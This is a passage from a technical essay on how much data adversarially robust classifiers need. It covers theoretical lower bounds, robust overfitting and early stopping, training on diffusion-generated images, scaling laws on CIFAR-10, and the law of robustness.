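The extra factor $d^*$ is gone from the sample size but remains in the computation. The vote must be right at every perturbation of an input, so a small random selection of runs has to reproduce the full vote at all inputs at once. Montasser proves that order $d^*$ runs are enough. Hanneke and Shaeiri also replace their $2^n$ subsets with order $d^*$ randomly selected ones, plus a logarithmic term, for each initial segment of the sample.

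Montasser also proves a matching lower bound. For every VC dimension and every sample size, there are classes with $d^* = 2^{d_{\mathrm{VC}}+1} - 1$ on which any learner limited to $d^* - 1$ runs can have robust risk above one fifth with probability at least one third, even though some classifier in the class has zero robust risk. For $d_{\mathrm{VC}} = 10$, 2,046 runs can be too few at any sample size. Without an adversary, three runs of ordinary empirical risk minimisation and a majority vote are enough for the optimal rate.

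Each hard class contains the perfect classifier among a very large number of others, so the runs are unlikely to return it. If there are fewer than $d^*$ runs, there are two inputs that every returned classifier labels identically but the perfect classifier labels differently. The learner can't determine which of the two is positive, so whatever it predicts, an adversary who can move test inputs to these points will cause an error about half the time.

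This lower bound applies to learners that access the class only through robust empirical risk minimisation. A learner that uses the structure of a specific class may need fewer runs. The number of runs is also far smaller for many familiar classes, since $d^*$ equals $d_{\mathrm{VC}}$ for half-spaces and is polynomial in $d_{\mathrm{VC}}$ for feed-forward networks with threshold units. The runs are independent, so they can take place in parallel, whereas the 2019 boosting method had to choose its voters one after another.

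Each run must minimise the robust error exactly, but adversarial training of a neural network does so only approximately. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether a vote among adversarially trained networks would reduce robust overfitting.

### Why the Gaussian lower bounds still hold

Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for Gaussian data, an adversary can raise the required sample size from one example to order $\sqrt d/\log d$. The 2026 results show that an adversary does not change the order of the sample size required for the hardest distribution. These results are consistent because the Gaussian result compares sample sizes with and without an adversary on the same distribution, while the hardest distribution with an adversary may differ from the hardest one without.

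Suppose there were only two distributions. Learning the first takes 1 example without an adversary and 100 with one, and learning the second takes 10,000 in both cases. The adversary multiplies the number of examples for the first by 100, but the worst case over the two is 10,000 with or without it.

For example, in linear classification in 10,000 dimensions, the worst-case sample size for an error of 1% is $d_{\mathrm{VC}}/\varepsilon$ ignoring constants, or about a million examples, with or without an adversary. In the Gaussian model, the averaging rule needed only one example without an adversary and about six with an adversary, because it uses the known shape of the data. The lower bound for that model grows more slowly than $d$, so it stays far below the worst-case sample size.

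Linearly separable data whose margin does not exceed the perturbation radius reach that limit. The ordinary error is of order $1/n$ and the robust error is of order $d/n$, so in 10,000 dimensions, the adversary raises the sample size needed for a 1% error from on the order of a hundred examples to on the order of a million. By the theorem of Hanneke and Shaeiri, the adversary cannot raise it further by more than a constant factor.

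An experiment on photographs also concerns one distribution, and it usually trains a single network instead of taking a vote. If learning against an adversary takes many more samples in such an experiment, the reason may be that the photographs are an easy distribution that the adversary makes harder, or that a single network needs more data than a vote would.

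## How much data robust neural networks have needed in experiments

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reached about 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an $\ell_\infty$ adversary of radius 8/255. Wang, Pang and colleagues raised this to 71% in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), with the same 50,000 training images, no outside images, and a network with 267 million parameters.

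### Stopping early

Part of the early shortfall came from training for too long. Rice and colleagues trained networks on four image datasets and recorded both the lowest robust test error at any epoch and the average over the last five. The table gives all errors as percentages.

| Data set | Adversary | Lowest error | Final error | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
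| SVHN | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_2$, 76/255 | 63.0 | 94.8 | 31.8 |

The lowest errors are slightly optimistic because the best epoch was chosen on the test set. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, some 25 times as many as CIFAR-10, yet it has by far the largest increase. It also has 1,000 classes and much larger images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sample size. Still, it shows that a large training set alone does not prevent robust overfitting.

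Early stopping reduced robust error about as much as the newer algorithms of the time did. Plain PGD training, stopped early, had a robust error of 43.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with the 43.4% originally reported for TRADES. When Rice and colleagues reran TRADES, its error was 44.1% at the best epoch and 50.6% at the end of training. Penalties on the weights and two common kinds of data augmentation did no better than early stopping, and larger networks still overfitted. Only adding unlabelled images beat early stopping alone, and only at some epochs.

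### Images from a generator

Carmon and colleagues had already shown that extra unlabelled photographs improve robustness. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) used a three-step method to test whether extra images generated from only the original 50,000 could help too.

1. Train an image generator and an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the 50,000 images.
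2. Draw new images from the generator and label them with the classifier, which is right on 95.68% of test images.
3. Train a robust network on a mixture of real and generated images.

The best generator was a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise step by step. The table gives robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255 against a mixture of AutoAttack and a further targeted attack.

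| Network | Parameters | No generated images | 1 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 50.64 | – | 58.50 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 54.44 | 60.73 | 63.38 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 57.14 | 63.58 | 66.10 |

The smallest network with 100 million generated images scores higher than the largest with none. Going from 36 to 267 million parameters adds between 2.7 and 2.9 points in every column, and the first million images add 6.3 points to one wide network and 6.4 to the other. Over this range, the gains from larger networks and more images add up, and neither size nor data looks like the sole bottleneck. Going from 1 million to 100 million images adds only about 2.6 points, and part of that gain comes from training the networks with 100 million images for five times as many steps.

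The generated images carry no information about the data beyond what comes from the 50,000 real images and the design of the generator, so the number of independent examples, $n$, is still 50,000. A lower bound that holds for every learning algorithm, like the one from Schmidt and colleagues, also holds for an algorithm that trains a generator as one of its steps. The original sample was therefore enough for the nine-point gain from 57.14% to 66.10%. Before this work, the best network trained with outside photographs had reached 65.87%, slightly less than the best result with generated images.

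A generator can supply unlimited new training images, so a robust network need not memorise any of them, but the network learns the generator's distribution rather than the real one. Gowal and colleagues measured the difference by training on generated images only. Robust accuracy was higher on new generated images than on the real test set, by 5.74 points with the diffusion model and by 51.61 points with BigGAN, an older kind of generator. They call this a generalisation gap, but it compares accuracy on two test distributions and does not measure memorisation of training examples.

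Even a million blurry images, drawn from a Gaussian distribution fitted to each class, raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points. The labels did not have to be very accurate either. When the classifier that labelled the images was right only 74.47% of the time, the two wide networks still reached robust accuracies of 58.15% and 59.83%, which were 2.6 and 3.8 points lower than with the better labels.

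Results elsewhere were smaller. At the same $\ell_\infty$ radius, a million generated images raised WideResNet-28-10 from 56.83% to 60.90% on SVHN and from 21.56% to 26.66% on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 reached 33.49%, compared with 30.03% before. For ImageNet at radius 4/255, 5 million generated images took a 152-layer network from 44.44% to 45.30% after 200 epochs, and a 50-layer network from 42.57% to 42.75%, which is hardly a difference. Doubling the training time from 100 to 200 epochs did more for the deeper network, adding 4.4 points without generated images and 3.0 with them. (Longer training helped here, unlike in the earlier ImageNet runs, probably because the learning rate fell gradually and the weights were averaged.)

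Better generators then led to more robust networks. Wang and colleagues used a newer diffusion model and reached robust accuracy of 70.69% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found that aligning the classifier's internal representations with those of a diffusion model during training consistently improved robustness across data sets, beyond what the generated images achieve.

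### Scaling laws at one radius

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied the number of images systematically. They trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images of several qualities. The adversary was always the $\ell_\infty$ one with radius 8/255. To the resulting test losses they fitted the formula

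$$\frac{A_1}{p^{a}} + \frac{A_2}{m^{b}} + E,$$

where $p$ is the number of parameters and $m$ the number of generated images. The first term falls as the network grows, the second falls as the data grow, and $E$ is what would remain with unlimited amounts of both. $A_2$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the images, which they measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). This is zero when generated and real images have the same statistics in the feature space of a standard network. The fitted formula predicted the losses well for two generators that they had left out of the fit.

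With good images, the best use of more computation is to enlarge the network and the data set at about the same rate. A hundredfold increase calls for 9 times as many parameters and 11 times as many images. With the worst images, a simpler fit gives 29 times as many parameters and only 3.5 times as many images for the same increase, because poor images stop being informative sooner.

By this rule, the 267-million-parameter network of 2023 was too big for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues spent the same computation on a 79-million-parameter network and more images, and reached 71.59%. At that budget, the earlier network had needed more images, not more parameters. Their best network, WideResNet-94-16, reached 73.71% against AutoAttack and 93.68% on unperturbed images. It has about 365 million parameters, extrapolating from shallower versions, and it processed 500 million images, 300 million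 of them distinct. Training took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, partly because each training step against a 10-step attack takes about 9 times as much computation as an ordinary step (27 forward passes' worth instead of 3).

More images of the same quality would soon have stopped helping. For one of the better generators, with an FID of 1.76, the fitted loss at $10^{25}$ operations is 0.61, and it would fall only to 0.56 with unlimited images and parameters. With perfect images (an FID of zero), the loss at the same budget would be 0.53. This hypothetical case is the study's closest equivalent to training on fresh real photographs. However, FID is an imperfect guide to how useful the images are. In the experiments of Gowal and colleagues, a generator with a slightly better FID than the diffusion model (2.57 against 3.15) gave a robust accuracy 2.6 points lower.

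The formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with perfect images. To see why, Bartoldson and colleagues showed three people the 2,629 perturbed test images that had fooled their best network. If people classified all the other perturbed images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the perturbation had removed the labelled object or made it look convincingly like something else. With those 727 excluded from the test set, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%.

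I would not rely heavily on the agreement between the two figures near 90%, because the three people were members of the research team and the estimate for reaching human performance, $10^{30}$ operations, is four billion times the largest run in the fit, which took about $2.5\times10^{20}$. An image that misleads people also does not prove that every classifier must fail on it, which would require an image of another class within distance $2r$ of the original. The study does show that at 8/255 the label counted as correct is sometimes one that people no longer see in the picture, so some of the missing accuracy is not due to the sample size.

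### The cost of a larger radius

These scaling curves don't show how the required number of images grows with $r$, because every run used the same radius. Comparing the two standard adversaries on CIFAR-10 doesn't show this either. A million generated images removed 15% of WideResNet-70-16's error against each adversary. The error fell by 6.44 points from 42.86% against the $\ell_\infty$ adversary, and by 3.81 points from 25.50% against the $\ell_2$ adversary of radius 128/255.

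The next improvement was instead larger against the $\ell_2$ adversary. Wang and colleagues removed about 23% of the previous best error there, reaching 84.86% robust accuracy, and about 14% against the $\ell_\infty$ adversary. There is no steady pattern, and no reason to expect one, because neither ball contains the other and so the two cannot be treated as a small and a large radius.

Schmidt and colleagues varied both the radius and the number of real images in their 2018 experiments. They trained their networks before early stopping became routine and before generated data was used, and the later gains at $n = 50{,}000$ suggest that the same robust accuracy would now take fewer real images. It is harder to guess whether the ratio of the sample sizes needed at two radii would also shrink, because better methods help at every radius. In the later experiments, Xiao and colleagues varied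 only the radius, and Cheng and colleagues varied only the sample size.

### Enough examples but too few parameters

A network may also lack robustness because it has too few parameters. In 2021, Bubeck and Sellke proved what they called a universal law of robustness for models with $p$ parameters that fit $n$ noisy labels with error below the noise level. The theorem assumes that the inputs, like Gaussian ones, satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function that changes slowly with the input is nearly constant over most of the distribution.

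Under these conditions, the model's output must change by at least the order of $\sqrt{nd/p}$ per unit change in the input. A smooth fit therefore takes on the order of $nd$ parameters, whereas fitting the labels without requiring smoothness takes only about $n$. For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is about 154 million. More data make a smooth fit harder, since $p$ must grow with $n$ to keep the same smoothness.

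The theorem's requirement of $nd$ parameters applies only to robust networks that fit the noise in their training labels. The best network of Bartoldson and colleagues has about 1.2 parameters per distinct training image, not the 3,072 that $nd$ would give. This is consistent with the theorem because a network that sees each image only once or twice need not fit the label noise. The relevant dimension may also be much smaller than the number of pixel values if photographs lie near a low-dimensional surface.

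A classifier's output jumps at the decision boundary, so its rate of change is not a useful measure. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replace it with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They call this distance "class stability", but it is unrelated to uniform stability. For finite classes with $p$ as the logarithm of their size, they prove that a classifier whose training error is at least $\varepsilon$ below the lowest risk in the class has an average distance of at most the order of

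$$\frac1\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{c\,p}{nd}}$$

when $p \ge n$, where $c$ measures the spread of the data. For Gaussian inputs $\sqrt c$ is about their typical length. With $p = n$ and the dimension of CIFAR-10, the average distance is then about 1.8% of that length, times a constant over $\varepsilon$. Doubling the distance that the bound permits takes four times as many parameters.

The average distance from inputs to the decision boundary does not determine robust accuracy. If half the inputs lie 0.1 from the boundary and half lie 2 from it, the average is 1.05, but an adversary that can move each input by up to 0.5 can flip half the predictions.

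Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected and convolutional networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until they fitted at least 99% of the training set. They estimated the distance from the data to the decision boundary by raising the attack radius until the prediction changed. This distance grew with width and then levelled off. The widest fully connected network on CIFAR-10, with eight hidden layers of 2,048 units, had about 36 million parameters, less than a quarter of $nd$, and a test accuracy of only around 50%. These results support the claim that wider networks can keep their boundaries further from the data. The training sets stayed the same size, so the experiments do not show how the distance depends on $n$.

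More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the law to the robust generalisation gap for squared loss. The connection takes one short argument. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the label noise, and let the model's output change by at most $\Lambda$ per unit change in the input. The robust risk of any model is at least $\sigma^2$. If the model fits the training labels exactly, an adversary of radius $r$ can raise its training loss to at most $(\Lambda r)^2$. So the robust gap is at least

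$$\sigma^2 - (\Lambda r)^2.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and $\Lambda r = 0.1$, the gap is at least 0.24. Unlike most results about adversarial training, this is a lower bound, but the noise causes the gap rather than the adversary, since the gap is already 0.25 at radius zero.

From this they derive lower bounds on $\Lambda$. Over all models of a given smoothness, the bound is of order $n^{1/d}$, whatever the radius. For CIFAR-10, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.0035, so the bound gives almost no information about how $\Lambda$ depends on the sample size. For models with low robust risk, they obtain a bound that does depend on the radius and conclude that the order of $\Lambda$ changes. I think this dependence comes from the proof. A model that meets their conditions at radius $r$ also meets them at radius zero, so the larger bound for radius zero applies to it too. The paper has no experiments.

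### Stability theory and the measurements

The measured trends run in the same directions as the stability bounds. The bounds grow with the length of training, and robust test error rises late in training on all four data sets used by Rice and colleagues. The bounds also grow with the perturbation radius and shrink as the sample grows, which matches what Xiao and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues found for networks.

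*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader comparison, covering 229 models, 7 data sets and 10 architectures. Adversarially trained models had larger generalisation errors than models trained on random perturbations, though in most cases they resisted both adversarial and random perturbations better. One would expect the larger errors if searching for the worst perturbation makes training less stable.

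The theorem in the same paper is too loose to explain the difference. It extends the approximate-smoothness bound of Xiao and colleagues, but its slack does not vanish when the perturbation radius is zero. If all the constants equal 1 and there is no adversary, the part of the bound that does not shrink with $n$ is $\frac43T$ after $T$ training steps, which exceeds 1 after a single step. Like most researchers in this area, Zhang and colleagues assume the Lipschitz and smoothness constants.

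Without measured values of $L$ and $M$, an observed gap cannot contradict a stability bound, because one can always choose constants large enough to cover it. The curves for generated data also cannot show whether the radius leaves a gap that no amount of data removes. In the scaling-law runs, the network saw nearly every image only once, so it had little chance to overfit through repetition. The robust *loss* levelled off in those runs, which can come from the generator, the architecture or the best achievable robust risk, but the disputed term in the stability bounds concerns the *gap* between test and training loss.

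A direct test would need many real images, several radii and repeated passes over the data. SVHN has enough images to vary $n$ a hundredfold. One could train the same network for the same number of steps at each radius and sample size, and record the robust gap. During training, one could also estimate $M$ from how much the parameter gradient changes between two perturbed versions of an image. If the gap at a fixed radius kept falling towards zero as $n$ grew, the constant radius term would be an artefact of the proofs for networks too, as it is for the linear loss.
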